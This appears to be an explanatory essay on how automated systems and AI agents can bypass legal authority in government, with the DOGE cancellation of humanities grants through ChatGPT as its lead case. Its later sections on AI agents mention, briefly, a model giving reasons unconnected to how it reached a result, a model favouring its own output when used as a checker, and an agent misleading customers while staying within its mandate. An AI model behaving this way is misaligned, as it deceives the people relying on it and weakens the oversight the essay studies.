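The question included the words "at all" and no definition was given, so almost anything could qualify. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and an edition of ancient Roman laws. It also answered yes for digitising old Boston Pops concert tapes, on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes inclusion.

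McDonald did not know these reasons came from ChatGPT. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any project whose listed reason showed no link to DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. Fox then sent the termination letters from an email address outside NEH. McDonald had let DOGE use his name but had not typed the signature himself.

DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. It cancelled 1,057 because it had classified them as related to DEI. It cancelled most of the rest because they came from the previous administration or did not fit the new administration's priorities.

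| Step | NEH's usual practice | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the application | Experts and staff read the proposal | DOGE staff read a short description in a spreadsheet |
| Expert advice | Peer reviewers, staff and a national council advise the chair | DOGE staff ignored the earlier reviews and used ChatGPT |
| Reason for ending a grant | The recipient broke the grant's terms | A supposed link to DEI, the Biden years or unwanted priorities |
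| Decision | The chair decides | DOGE staff decided and rejected the chair's objections |

Of the missing steps, the chair's decision was the one that DOGE could not lawfully replace. The statute requires the chair to wait for the council's recommendation before approving or refusing an application, but it does not require the council's advice every time the agency ends a grant. The other omissions still made the results worse, because the applications and expert reviews would have shown what the projects were about.

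### Three separate violations

McMahon first considered who had authority to decide. Congress gave NEH's funding powers to the agency's chair and gave DOGE none. An executive order can only tell officials how to use powers they already have. The orders left decisions about grants to agency heads, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory".

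McDonald testified that he had been the "final decider". McMahon did not believe him, because of his email to Fox and his inability to explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. Her conclusion about authority would have been the same even if Fox had never used ChatGPT, or had read every application closely and judged it well.

The second violation concerned free speech, and would have remained even if McDonald had chosen every grant himself. The government does not have to fund scholars, but when it runs a programme to support their own work, it may not withdraw money because it dislikes the views it thinks they express. McMahon held that DOGE had done this by targeting DEI, and that it had also penalised recipients for a perceived association with the Biden administration. She accepted that a new administration may set different lawful priorities for future grants.

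Third, McMahon held that DOGE had violated equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants. One of the grants was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that the documentary was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". The government argued for a lenient test, saying it had not classified grants by protected characteristics, but McMahon found that the evidence flatly contradicted this.

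The equal-protection holding may be the easiest of the three to dispute, because DOGE sorted projects by subject, and a historian of Black America may not be Black. But the free-speech holding covers many of the same grants, so those recipients did not depend on the equal-protection holding alone.

McMahon did not decide the plaintiffs' further claim that the process was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal complaint when a US agency reasons carelessly. Recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful that her court could hear that claim about grants. Her ruling therefore does not settle the general question of whether an agency may sort files by asking a chatbot a vague question.

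### Why the government could not blame ChatGPT

The government suggested that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and acted on the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and kept the grant. In his testimony, Fox defended ChatGPT's classification of the Colfax film and of a film about Jewish women in slave labour during the Holocaust.

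If the government's argument had succeeded, officials could have avoided constitutional limits by asking software a vague question and not checking the answer, and they would have been better protected the less they understood the tool.

The court in Pintarich had asked whether an official had reached a conclusion. McMahon looked instead at who had chosen the method and used its results. Her approach suits automated decisions better, because it still identifies someone responsible when nobody has thought about the individual case.

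She also suggested that ChatGPT might have supplied reasons for cancelling grants because Fox's repeated questions implied that he wanted them. Nobody tested this, and the wording of the question alone may explain the answers. Running the same descriptions with a clear definition of DEI and comparing the answers would have been a useful check.

### The government's case and the appeal

Government lawyers argued that the cuts lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced discretionary spending. They relied partly on a regulation that lets an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities. They also cited Supreme Court cases that let the government choose which activities to pay for.

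This argument is partly right. Voters can expect a new president to change what the government funds, and agency staff should not be able to block every change by working slowly. But the regulation gives the power to the agency, and only "to the extent authorized by law". Congress had also told NEH to support work on the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. An administration that wants to exclude such work has to persuade Congress to change the statute.

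The government's main procedural argument was that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government and can award money. McMahon disagreed because the plaintiffs based their claims on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's authority, and they wanted her to cancel the terminations rather than order payment.

On the evening of the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). The government usually has 60 days to appeal in such cases. In an appeal, whether the grant recipients sued in the right court could matter as much as what DOGE did, because the Supreme Court's emergency orders had left judges divided over where such recipients should sue.

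### A ruling thirteen months later

The court gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted. It certified a class of affected recipients, declared that the terminations had no legal effect and ordered the government to withdraw the letters, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*. The government may not enforce the terminations or give the money to anyone else, as Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) explains.

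But the order did not require the government to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Recipients who want a court to order payment may need to file a second case in the Court of Federal Claims. That court cannot hear a claim while another case about largely the same facts is pending elsewhere, so they may have to finish the first case before starting the second.

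Other recipients face the same problem. In August 2026 a federal appeals court blocked a mass freeze on Biden-era grants but said agencies could not be forced to pay the grants out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

Even full payment would not give Elizabeth Kadetsky back the year she lost. She had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade, and she said NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university job. Her grant was due to run until 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling. The ruling gives dates for five individual recipients' grants, four of which would already have ended by then. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship that depended on NEH money.

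In 2025 McMahon limited the damage with an interim order that suspended the terminations and barred NEH from committing the money elsewhere while the case continued. Without that order, the money might have been gone by the time the plaintiffs won in 2026.

McMahon based that order on free speech, because the plaintiffs had not yet shown that they were likely to win on DOGE's authority. The evidence was still hidden. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, with nothing about ChatGPT or how the grants had been selected. After McMahon ordered a proper search, the government produced about 3,700 more. A recipient with only the termination letter could not have known that DOGE had made the decision.

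Some accounts still attribute the cancellations to McDonald. The Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry covering the 2026 ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, says he cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates.

### When programmers change the law

A bypass can also happen inside an agency, without anyone intending to exceed their powers. The legal scholar Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes how this can happen when programmers turn statutes and regulations into code. If they misread a rule or fill a gap in it, the computer applies their version to everyone. The agency has then changed its policy in practice without following the procedure for changing it.

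In the United States, that procedure is usually "notice and comment". An agency publishes a proposed rule, lets the public respond, considers the responses and publishes the final rule with an explanation. People who would lose money can object in advance, which they can't do when a rule exists only in code they have never seen. A court can then check whether the agency dealt with their objections.

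Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which decided who could receive Medicaid (public health insurance), food stamps and other benefits. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

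In Colorado, those limits on cancer patients took effect because someone had written them into a program, whereas a legislature would have had to vote for them in public. A caseworker who trusted the program would have told a patient, in good faith, that she did not qualify.

Ryan Calo and Citron took the argument further in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislatures give agencies broad powers because agencies are supposed to have expertise and respond flexibly to new facts. An agency that hands its decisions to software its staff can't explain gives up the qualities that justified its power. Abiri summarises their objections as being that people lose fair procedures and reasons, the public loses its part in making the rules, and courts get records too thin to review.

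Calo and Citron want agencies to keep using software where it improves what agencies are meant to be good at. A program that finds every regulation affecting a claimant might make a caseworker more expert, but her expertise becomes irrelevant if a program shows her only a refusal.

### Haven't agencies always used forms and manuals?

Defenders of automation can reply that none of this is new. Forms have always determined which facts an office collects. Manuals interpret statutes for staff, usually without public consultation, which US law allows for many kinds of guidance. Contractors ran benefit offices and processed claims long before machine learning. If an agency had to consult the public about every line of code, it would struggle to make even minor corrections.

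This is a good argument against requiring formal rule-making for all software, but it is less convincing when the code changes who gets what. A caseworker who finds a mistake in a manual can often ignore it or ask her supervisor, and a claimant's lawyer can read the manual and quote it in court. The caseworker may have no way to override code, and the lawyer may never see it. An error in code also reaches every office at once, whereas some staff would have misread or sensibly ignored a bad instruction on paper.

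A sensible test is whether the agency could have made the same change in a paper manual without consultation. If so, it should be able to make the change in code, as long as it publishes the change and staff can depart from it where the law allows. If a new paper rule would have required notice and comment, the coded version should require them too.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care disabled people received under Medicaid. The state then began using an algorithm to set the hours, and some people lost many hours of help each week. A state judge later blocked the algorithm because the state had not given proper public notice of it. Under the ruling, the state had to tell people about the new method and hear their objections before using it, whether or not the algorithm was accurate.

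### When the vendor decides what officials can do

A vendor can weaken an institution's power without breaking any rule about who decides. Suppose a statute lets benefit officers extend a deadline for someone in hospital, but the vendor's program has no field for an extension and closes the claim on day 30. The officer has the formal authority to extend the deadline but can't use it until the vendor adds the field, which it offers to do in nine months' time for €40,000. Until then, the program's deadline applies in practice, despite the statute.

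Houston's public school district bought teacher ratings from a company, SAS, whose software calculated them from students' test results. The district used the ratings in decisions about whether to keep teachers. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The district also said that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which would be expensive and could change everyone else's scores.

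The school board still had the formal power to dismiss or keep a teacher, but it judged teachers by scores that it had bought and could not examine or easily correct. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go to trial. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

An agency can't give away a discretion that the legislature told its officials to use, and it shouldn't hide that choice in a contract. This is true even though an agency may prefer a locked system because it keeps staff consistent, and vendors can reasonably reply that customers choose what to buy and that some secrecy protects their investment. A vendor also can't supply the missing authority by running its system well. Abiri makes a similar point about online platforms, whose appeal procedures may make their decisions less arbitrary but don't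 give them a public mandate.

Software can also lock officials out when no vendor is to blame, as Australia's system for cancelling job seekers' payments did.

### What would have prevented each bypass?

Congress had already named the chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) as the decision-maker on its grants, so a law naming one would not have saved them. DOGE succeeded because the termination letters could go out without him. NEH could have required the chair to approve each termination in its own grants system, which would reject any notice without his approval. He might still have given in to pressure, but he would have had to approve the terminations himself, and the record would show that he did.

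Written reasons are a weaker safeguard than they used to be. DOGE had a reason for nearly every grant it classified as DEI, because ChatGPT could produce a thousand quickly. A useful record would also state who wrote the reason, what they had read, which term of the grant the recipient had broken and whether software was involved. With that record, McDonald would have learned about ChatGPT before the letters went out.

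Such a record would also have slowed DOGE down. If McDonald had spent only ten minutes on each of 1,400 grants, he would have needed about 233 hours, nearly six working weeks. DOGE finished about three weeks after its first meeting with NEH's leaders. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees could not stall.

Publishing the rules in the software's code would have helped more in Colorado. Few claimants can read a program, so the agency should publish the rules in plain language with worked examples, and give specialists access to the code. A welfare lawyer who saw an asset limit for cancer patients could have pointed out that the law set no such limit. The agency could also have tested the software on invented claimants whose correct results it already knew. Citron recommended testing the code and opening it to public scrutiny, and argued that agencies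 should not automate policies that had never gone through proper rule-making.

Publication would probably not have stopped DOGE, which ignored rules that were already public. Publication is effective against mistakes and unannounced changes when the people in charge are willing to correct them.

An agency buying a system from a vendor should ideally act before it signs the contract. It should list every discretionary power the law gives its staff and require the software to support each one. The contract should let staff override a result and record why, give auditors and courts access to the method, and set a deadline and price for updating the software when the law changes. It should also let the agency switch off automatic decisions without the vendor's consent. These terms cost money, and a small town may have little bargaining power against a large supplier. Towns that need the same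 software could buy it together, or a national government could write standard terms that every public buyer must use.

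## Can institutions keep pace with systems that act at machine speed?

An agency may have the right to switch off its software but lack the people to check what the software does. A program can decide a thousand claims overnight. The law the program applies may also be older than the technology.

The two difficulties need different remedies, although people often describe both as institutions failing to keep up. Passing laws faster would help a parliament update old statutes, but it would not shorten a caseworker's queue. Hiring more caseworkers could shorten the queue without updating any statute.

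### Laws that arrive late

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for benefits systems start only in December 2027. In the meantime, companies began selling AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act fits such agents poorly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's responsibilities are easy to separate.

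The main example is an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. The shop lost money through many small decisions, a pattern that an inspection of the software before launch could easily have missed.

Lawmakers can make a law last longer by regulating what a system does to people, whatever technology it uses, as Canada's directive does. They can also let ministers update the details, as the UK did with the meaning of human involvement. Changes then take months instead of years, whether they strengthen or weaken a protection.

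### A queue that grows by 480 cases a day

Suppose an office's software makes 1,200 benefit decisions a day, and the law requires a person to review each one. The office has 20 reviewers, who each work on reviews for six hours a day and take ten minutes per case. Each reviewer finishes 36 cases a day, so together they finish 720, and the backlog grows by 480 cases a day.

After 20 working days, 9,600 cases are waiting. A claimant who joins the queue at that point will wait more than 13 working days for a ten-minute review. After a year of 250 working days, the wait is about eight months.

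| Minutes per case | Cases reviewed per day | Daily change in the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 720 | +480 |
| 8 | 900 | +300 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,440 | −240 |

Cutting reviews to six minutes lets the office keep up with each day's cases, but doesn't reduce the backlog of 9,600. At five minutes a case, the office can also clear the backlog in 40 working days. A manager under pressure therefore has a reason to keep shortening reviews, and each cut improves the figures immediately.

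Those figures leave out the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 3% of the decisions are wrong, or 36 a day, and reviewers who spend ten minutes on each decision catch 60% of the errors in the ones they review. Those decisions contain about 22 errors a day, and the reviewers correct 13. At six minutes each, they review every decision but must catch at least 36% of the errors to correct as many as before. If working faster cuts their catch rate to 25%, they correct only nine, even though the manager reports that the queue is under control.

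Rubber-stamping can develop in this way without anyone choosing it, because reviewers who skip the file meet the target while those who phone the claimant fall behind. An office with no spare capacity also never clears the backlog that builds up when staff are ill.

### Hire more reviewers

To review 1,200 cases a day at ten minutes each, the office needs 34 reviewers, 14 more than it has. If each reviewer costs €60,000 a year, the additional 14 cost €840,000 a year, or €2.80 per decision. People keep the same authority over every case, and the office needs no new technology.

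Institutions may find it easier to keep pace than talk of machine speed suggests. A program can decide a benefit claim in a fraction of a second, but the number of claims depends mostly on how many people need benefits.

Hiring more reviewers fails when the software creates its own cases, as Robodebt's did. If software at the invented office produced 12,000 decisions a day, the office would need 334 reviewers. Some checks also require skills that are hard to hire for. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide.

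### Hold the decision until someone has looked

The office can also make the software's decisions wait. The US Supreme Court imposed a similar delay on welfare offices in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York let recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but held a hearing only afterwards. The court ruled that the hearing must come first, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while she waited. It considered this risk more important than the extra cost to the state.

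The court was less strict about disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), where it allowed the government to stop payments before a full hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards against the burden on the government.

Delaying decisions for review is practical if an office delays only the harmful ones. Suppose 300 of the day's 1,200 decisions refuse or stop a benefit. The 20 reviewers have 7,200 minutes between them, or 24 minutes for each of the 300. The 900 approvals can take effect at once. People then decide every adverse case, but the office makes some mistaken approvals and keeps paying some people who turn out not to qualify.

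Holding a decision for review does little for a new applicant, who has no existing payments to continue in the meantime and needs an answer quickly. It also fails if the law lets a decision take effect automatically after, say, ten days, because the reviewers may not have reached the case by then.

### How stock exchanges slow their machines

Stock exchanges cannot have a person approve each trade, but they can stop trading long enough for people to react. They improved how they do this after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, mostly within minutes.

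An investment firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When frightened traders sold more, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster. In *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, put the sale at over $4 billion but saw no single cause, since markets were already nervous and buyers scarce.

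As buyers withdrew, some orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to be used, with some shares selling for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators.

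Exchanges already had a procedure for halting the whole market, but the fall was not broad enough to trigger it. A safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the contract's price soon began to recover. The pause was too short for anyone to deliberate, but it interrupted the cycle of selling.

In June 2010, exchanges began to pause trading in an individual stock for five minutes after a sharp price move. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that a mistaken trade could trigger this pause, because it came only after a trade at an extreme price. Price limits, introduced from April 2013 under the LULD Plan, prevent such trades by keeping prices within a band around the stock's average over the previous five minutes. The plan's website gives the example of a $25 stock that may trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the price stays stuck at a limit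 for 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend.

The regulators also lowered the thresholds for stopping the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

These safeguards work within seconds, but agreeing on them took years. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), the exchanges filed their plan for price limits in April 2011. The first limits applied two years later. The rules have changed since. For example, Markets Media's *Short Take Limit Up Limit Down for Life* describes an amendment that ended the doubling of the limits when the market opened.

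People also reviewed the trades after the crash. That evening, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled trades that were more than 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at 55% below that price got no relief. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* welcomed plans to make it clearer which trades FINRA would cancel.

Explaining the crash took much longer. Trades happen in microseconds, but the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) called reconstructing a few hours of them "an enormous undertaking". The regulators' staff released the preliminary report after 12 days and the final report after almost five months, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

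Under this arrangement, people give up control over individual trades but keep the power to set limits, cancel trades and change the rules. However, investors cannot sell during a pause, and pauses can also spread confusion. On 24 August 2015, the price limits triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that traders struggled to value because other trading had stopped too.

### What a benefits office can borrow

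Investors still own their shares when trading stops, but a claimant whose benefit stops may be unable to pay her rent. A benefits office should therefore pause the software's decision and keep the payment going.

The office also has no equivalent of a share price, which shows everyone within seconds that something is wrong. A wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal until someone examines it. After a pause in trading, buyers and sellers can settle on a new price among themselves, but an office has to establish the facts of each claim. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because paying a claimant later may not get her home back.

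An office can still set limits on totals. If its software normally stops 3% of the payments it checks but has stopped 9% by ten in the morning, the system could hold the rest until a manager has looked. This would catch a faulty update, and a similar cap on new investigations could have made officials justify Robodebt's huge increase. Such limits would not catch the rule that counted Dana's early wages in the wrong month, because if that rule wrongly refuses 4,000 people a year, it adds only 16 refusals per working day.

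### Check a sample, or only the risky cases

Reviewers who cannot examine every case can examine a random sample, cases with warning signs, or some of each. They can use warning signs to find the people who most need help, but only if someone has anticipated the problem. A random sample can reveal problems that nobody anticipated.

Suppose the office randomly selects one in ten of its 1,200 daily decisions for review. Reviewing these 120 cases takes 1,200 minutes, a sixth of the reviewers' time. If the early-wages rule affects 16 claims that day, the sample has about a 19% chance (0.9^16) of missing all of them. Within a few days, the sample will almost certainly include several affected claims, but the reviewers must still recognise the fault.

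Rare faults take longer to find. If one claim a day is affected, five days of sampling have only a 41% chance of including an affected claim. The office can improve its chances by sampling more heavily where a mistake would do the most harm, such as among people who would lose their entire income.

When people review only a sample of cases, they keep authority over the system's rules and the cases they review, but lose it over the rest. Most people affected by a fault get no help unless the office finds the fault and then traces and corrects their claims. Sampling also cannot satisfy a law that requires review of every case.

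### Write the judgment into rules beforehand

A person who cannot decide at the moment of action may be able to decide earlier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an architecture based on this idea, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It is designed for AI agents that buy, sell and make contracts, and the paper also explains how a government department could use it.

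Under the proposal, each agent goes on an independent register that links it to a legally responsible person, such as a company or a public body. That person signs a mandate stating what the agent may do, up to what value and for how long. The mandate exists both in ordinary legal language and in a form that software can read.

Before the agent acts, a program called a "legal interlock" compares the proposed act with the mandate. It can allow the act, deny it, send it to a person, or refer it to a central system if the decision depends on information held there. If the responsible person withdraws the agent's authority, its digital credentials become invalid, along with those of any agents it has created. Organisations that use the scheme would refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

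Blycha and colleagues compare the responsible person to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell shares. A trade within those settings can fairly be attributed to her, even if she is asleep when it happens. Large organisations have long similarly given employees authority within set limits.

The design might have helped the Australian job seekers whose payments the software kept cancelling after the law changed in 2022. A mandate can refer to the law in force at the time of each act, which could have exposed the mismatch between the software and the new law. But the new law gave officials discretion, which no fixed rule can exercise for them, so the interlock would have had to send each cancellation to a person.

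The interlock would not have helped Dana unless someone had foreseen her problem. Her recorded income was above the limit, so the refusal followed the rule officials had approved. A clause sending claims with two wage payments in one month to a caseworker would have caught the problem. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the interlock does not constrain anything the clauses omit. For example, an agent that runs an online shop could keep to its spending limit and approved trading partners while misleading customers about prices.

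They propose that a second program judge such conduct against a plain-language standard, such as a ban on misleading customers. This would cover more situations, but the office would then also depend on that program's judgment.

### Too many questions for one person

Sending difficult acts to a person creates a new queue. If a department's agents carry out 100,000 acts a day and the interlock sends 1% of them to staff, that makes 1,000 cases a day, more than the hypothetical office's reviewers can handle. The proposal's remedy for too many cases is to narrow the agent's powers or require a second approver. Narrower powers may contain a runaway agent, but a second approver adds to the work.

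The system also records who approves each act, so that careless approvals can be traced to a person. This would help investigators, but it could create what Elish called a moral crumple zone, in which an overworked employee takes the blame for a queue her managers designed. Blycha and colleagues accept that their architecture cannot ensure that people judge well.

Withdrawing authority may also take time. An organisation that has not heard about the withdrawal will keep accepting the agent's credential until it expires. If the credential lasts an hour and the agent acts ten times a second, it could act 36,000 times before then. Shorter-lived credentials reduce this risk, but honest agents must renew them more often.

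Blycha and colleagues have not yet shown that their proposal reduces harm. They are running simulations that compare agents under their design with agents under existing controls, and they list empirical validation as an open question. They also say that their claims to prevent certain failures "by construction" still need a formal specification and an explicit account of possible attacks. Independent tests are especially important because they are promoting a design on which two companies have filed provisional patent applications.

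An agency could test the interlock on old cases whose correct outcomes it knows, without letting it affect real claims. It should count the wrong acts the interlock allows, the right ones it blocks and the cases it sends to staff. A good result would not cover agents outside the scheme, and it would also depend on careful drafting, since Blycha and colleagues warn that poor drafting can do more harm than it prevents.

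### Let AI systems do some of the reviewing

An AI system could read every file and pass only the doubtful ones to people. If it passed on 200 of the day's 1,200 cases, the 20 reviewers would have 36 minutes for each case. An office would need to decide how much authority to give such a system. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks to administrative law for an answer, because legislatures and courts already oversee agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose.

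Caputo writes about governing AI itself, such as deciding when a company must test a new model for dangers. A benefits office could also use his general lessons about delegation.

He argues that people should delegate for specific, limited purposes and keep some questions for themselves. US law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. An office could tell an AI reviewer to look for conflicts between wage records and claimants' statements, but not to decide what counts as income.

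Agencies must also follow set procedures and give the real reasons for their decisions, not ones invented later. This lets a court check a decision even when the subject is too technical for the judge. An AI reviewer could likewise be required to cite the document behind each finding. Caputo adds that agencies should hear from the people affected, who often know things that experts do not. For a benefits office, this would mean letting claimants' organisations comment on the AI reviewer's instructions before it starts work.

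His remaining lessons favour delegation. He thinks overseers can balance an agency's freedom to use its expertise against the risk that it pursues the wrong goals, and that relying on someone more expert is often sensible. For example, he suggests that AI could propose a threshold for testing a model, while an accountable person might still need to accept or reject it.

The comparison with agencies has limits, and Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. A court can question an agency's officials under oath, and a minister can replace them. A language model can give a convincing reason that played no part in producing its result. Caputo hopes that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings could eventually offer a better guarantee than people can give about themselves. An office should not rely on these methods until someone has tested them on the office's own system.

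### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Using a second system to check the first adds little if both miss the same errors. If each misses 20% of errors, the pair will miss only 4% when their misses are unrelated, but still 20% when they miss exactly the same ones. Blycha and colleagues cite research in which a language model recognised its own output and rated it more highly than other models' work. They therefore suggest using a different model as the checker. This should help, though different models can still learn the same mistakes from similar data.

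The design also includes an AI component that learns from the responsible person's past decisions. The component may restrict what an agent does or require further approval, but may never extend the agent's authority. This is a sensible precaution for an agent that spends a company's money, because a blocked purchase can usually wait. A benefits office would have to apply it carefully, since blocking a payment can be the most harmful thing the system does. Its AI reviewer should be able to hold a refusal for a person to consider, but not to stop a payment.

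People would still have to check cases that the AI reviewer cleared. Suppose it refers 200 cases to the human reviewers and catches 29 of the day's 36 errors, leaving seven among the 1,000 cases it clears. Checking 40 randomly chosen cleared cases a day would take 400 of the reviewers' 7,200 minutes and should find five or six errors in 20 working days. The office could then estimate how many errors the AI reviewer was missing, and withdraw it if the number rose.

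If software takes this role, people keep authority over its instructions and the cases it refers to them, but they can no longer know first-hand what is in most files. The law may also prohibit using software this way for some reviews, as Colorado's August draft would have done.

### Must institutions automate to survive?

Blycha and colleagues argue that any legal and economic system shared by people and autonomous machines needs infrastructure like theirs to keep functioning. They expect broad economic instability if governments adopt legal controls much more slowly than companies deploy agents. Their argument is most plausible for agents that trade with one another thousands of times a minute, because a court case two years later may be too late to identify who was responsible.

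Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, is more pessimistic. He argues that even the most rigorous legal and political institutions cannot restrain autonomous AI, because a program has no legal personality and does not respond to punishment. He wants people to recognise the limits of those institutions and rethink them, though he does not recommend automating them. His argument has some force for software that runs across many countries and that nobody can switch off. It is weaker for a public agency's software, because courts can hold the agency responsible, as one did in the humanities-grants case.

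Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, predicts that AI agents will write, interpret and enforce law, and that their superhuman capacities will both strengthen and undermine legal institutions. A benefits office that could check every claim every day might find thousands of people it had underpaid. It might also pursue every late form that a caseworker would once have overlooked.

The futurist Frank Diana argues in his blog post *When Institutions Lose Fixed Authority* that deliberate delay gave institutions their legitimacy, because it allowed people to weigh evidence, disagree openly and see how officials reached a decision. But he also calls speed "a requirement for relevance", since slow institutions may end up enforcing rules that no longer fit the situation. The majority in *Goldberg* supported delay more firmly, holding that people have a constitutional right to a hearing before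 they lose welfare.

Neither side's case applies to every kind of delay. A reviewer might protect a claimant by spending ten minutes with the file or making a phone call, but the thirteen days a case waits in a queue protect nobody. Software can collect documents, arrange appointments and flag conflicting records without taking over the decision, which would leave reviewers more time to read files and talk to claimants.

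Some decisions must happen within seconds, such as blocking a payment to a bank account that a thief has just taken over. Software can place a short hold on the money, provided a person can review the hold the same day and the claimant can get emergency help in the meantime. Very little else in a benefits office is so urgent. The ministry chooses how many cases its software opens and when its decisions take effect. If its staff can properly review 720 cases a day, it can set the software to propose no more than 720.
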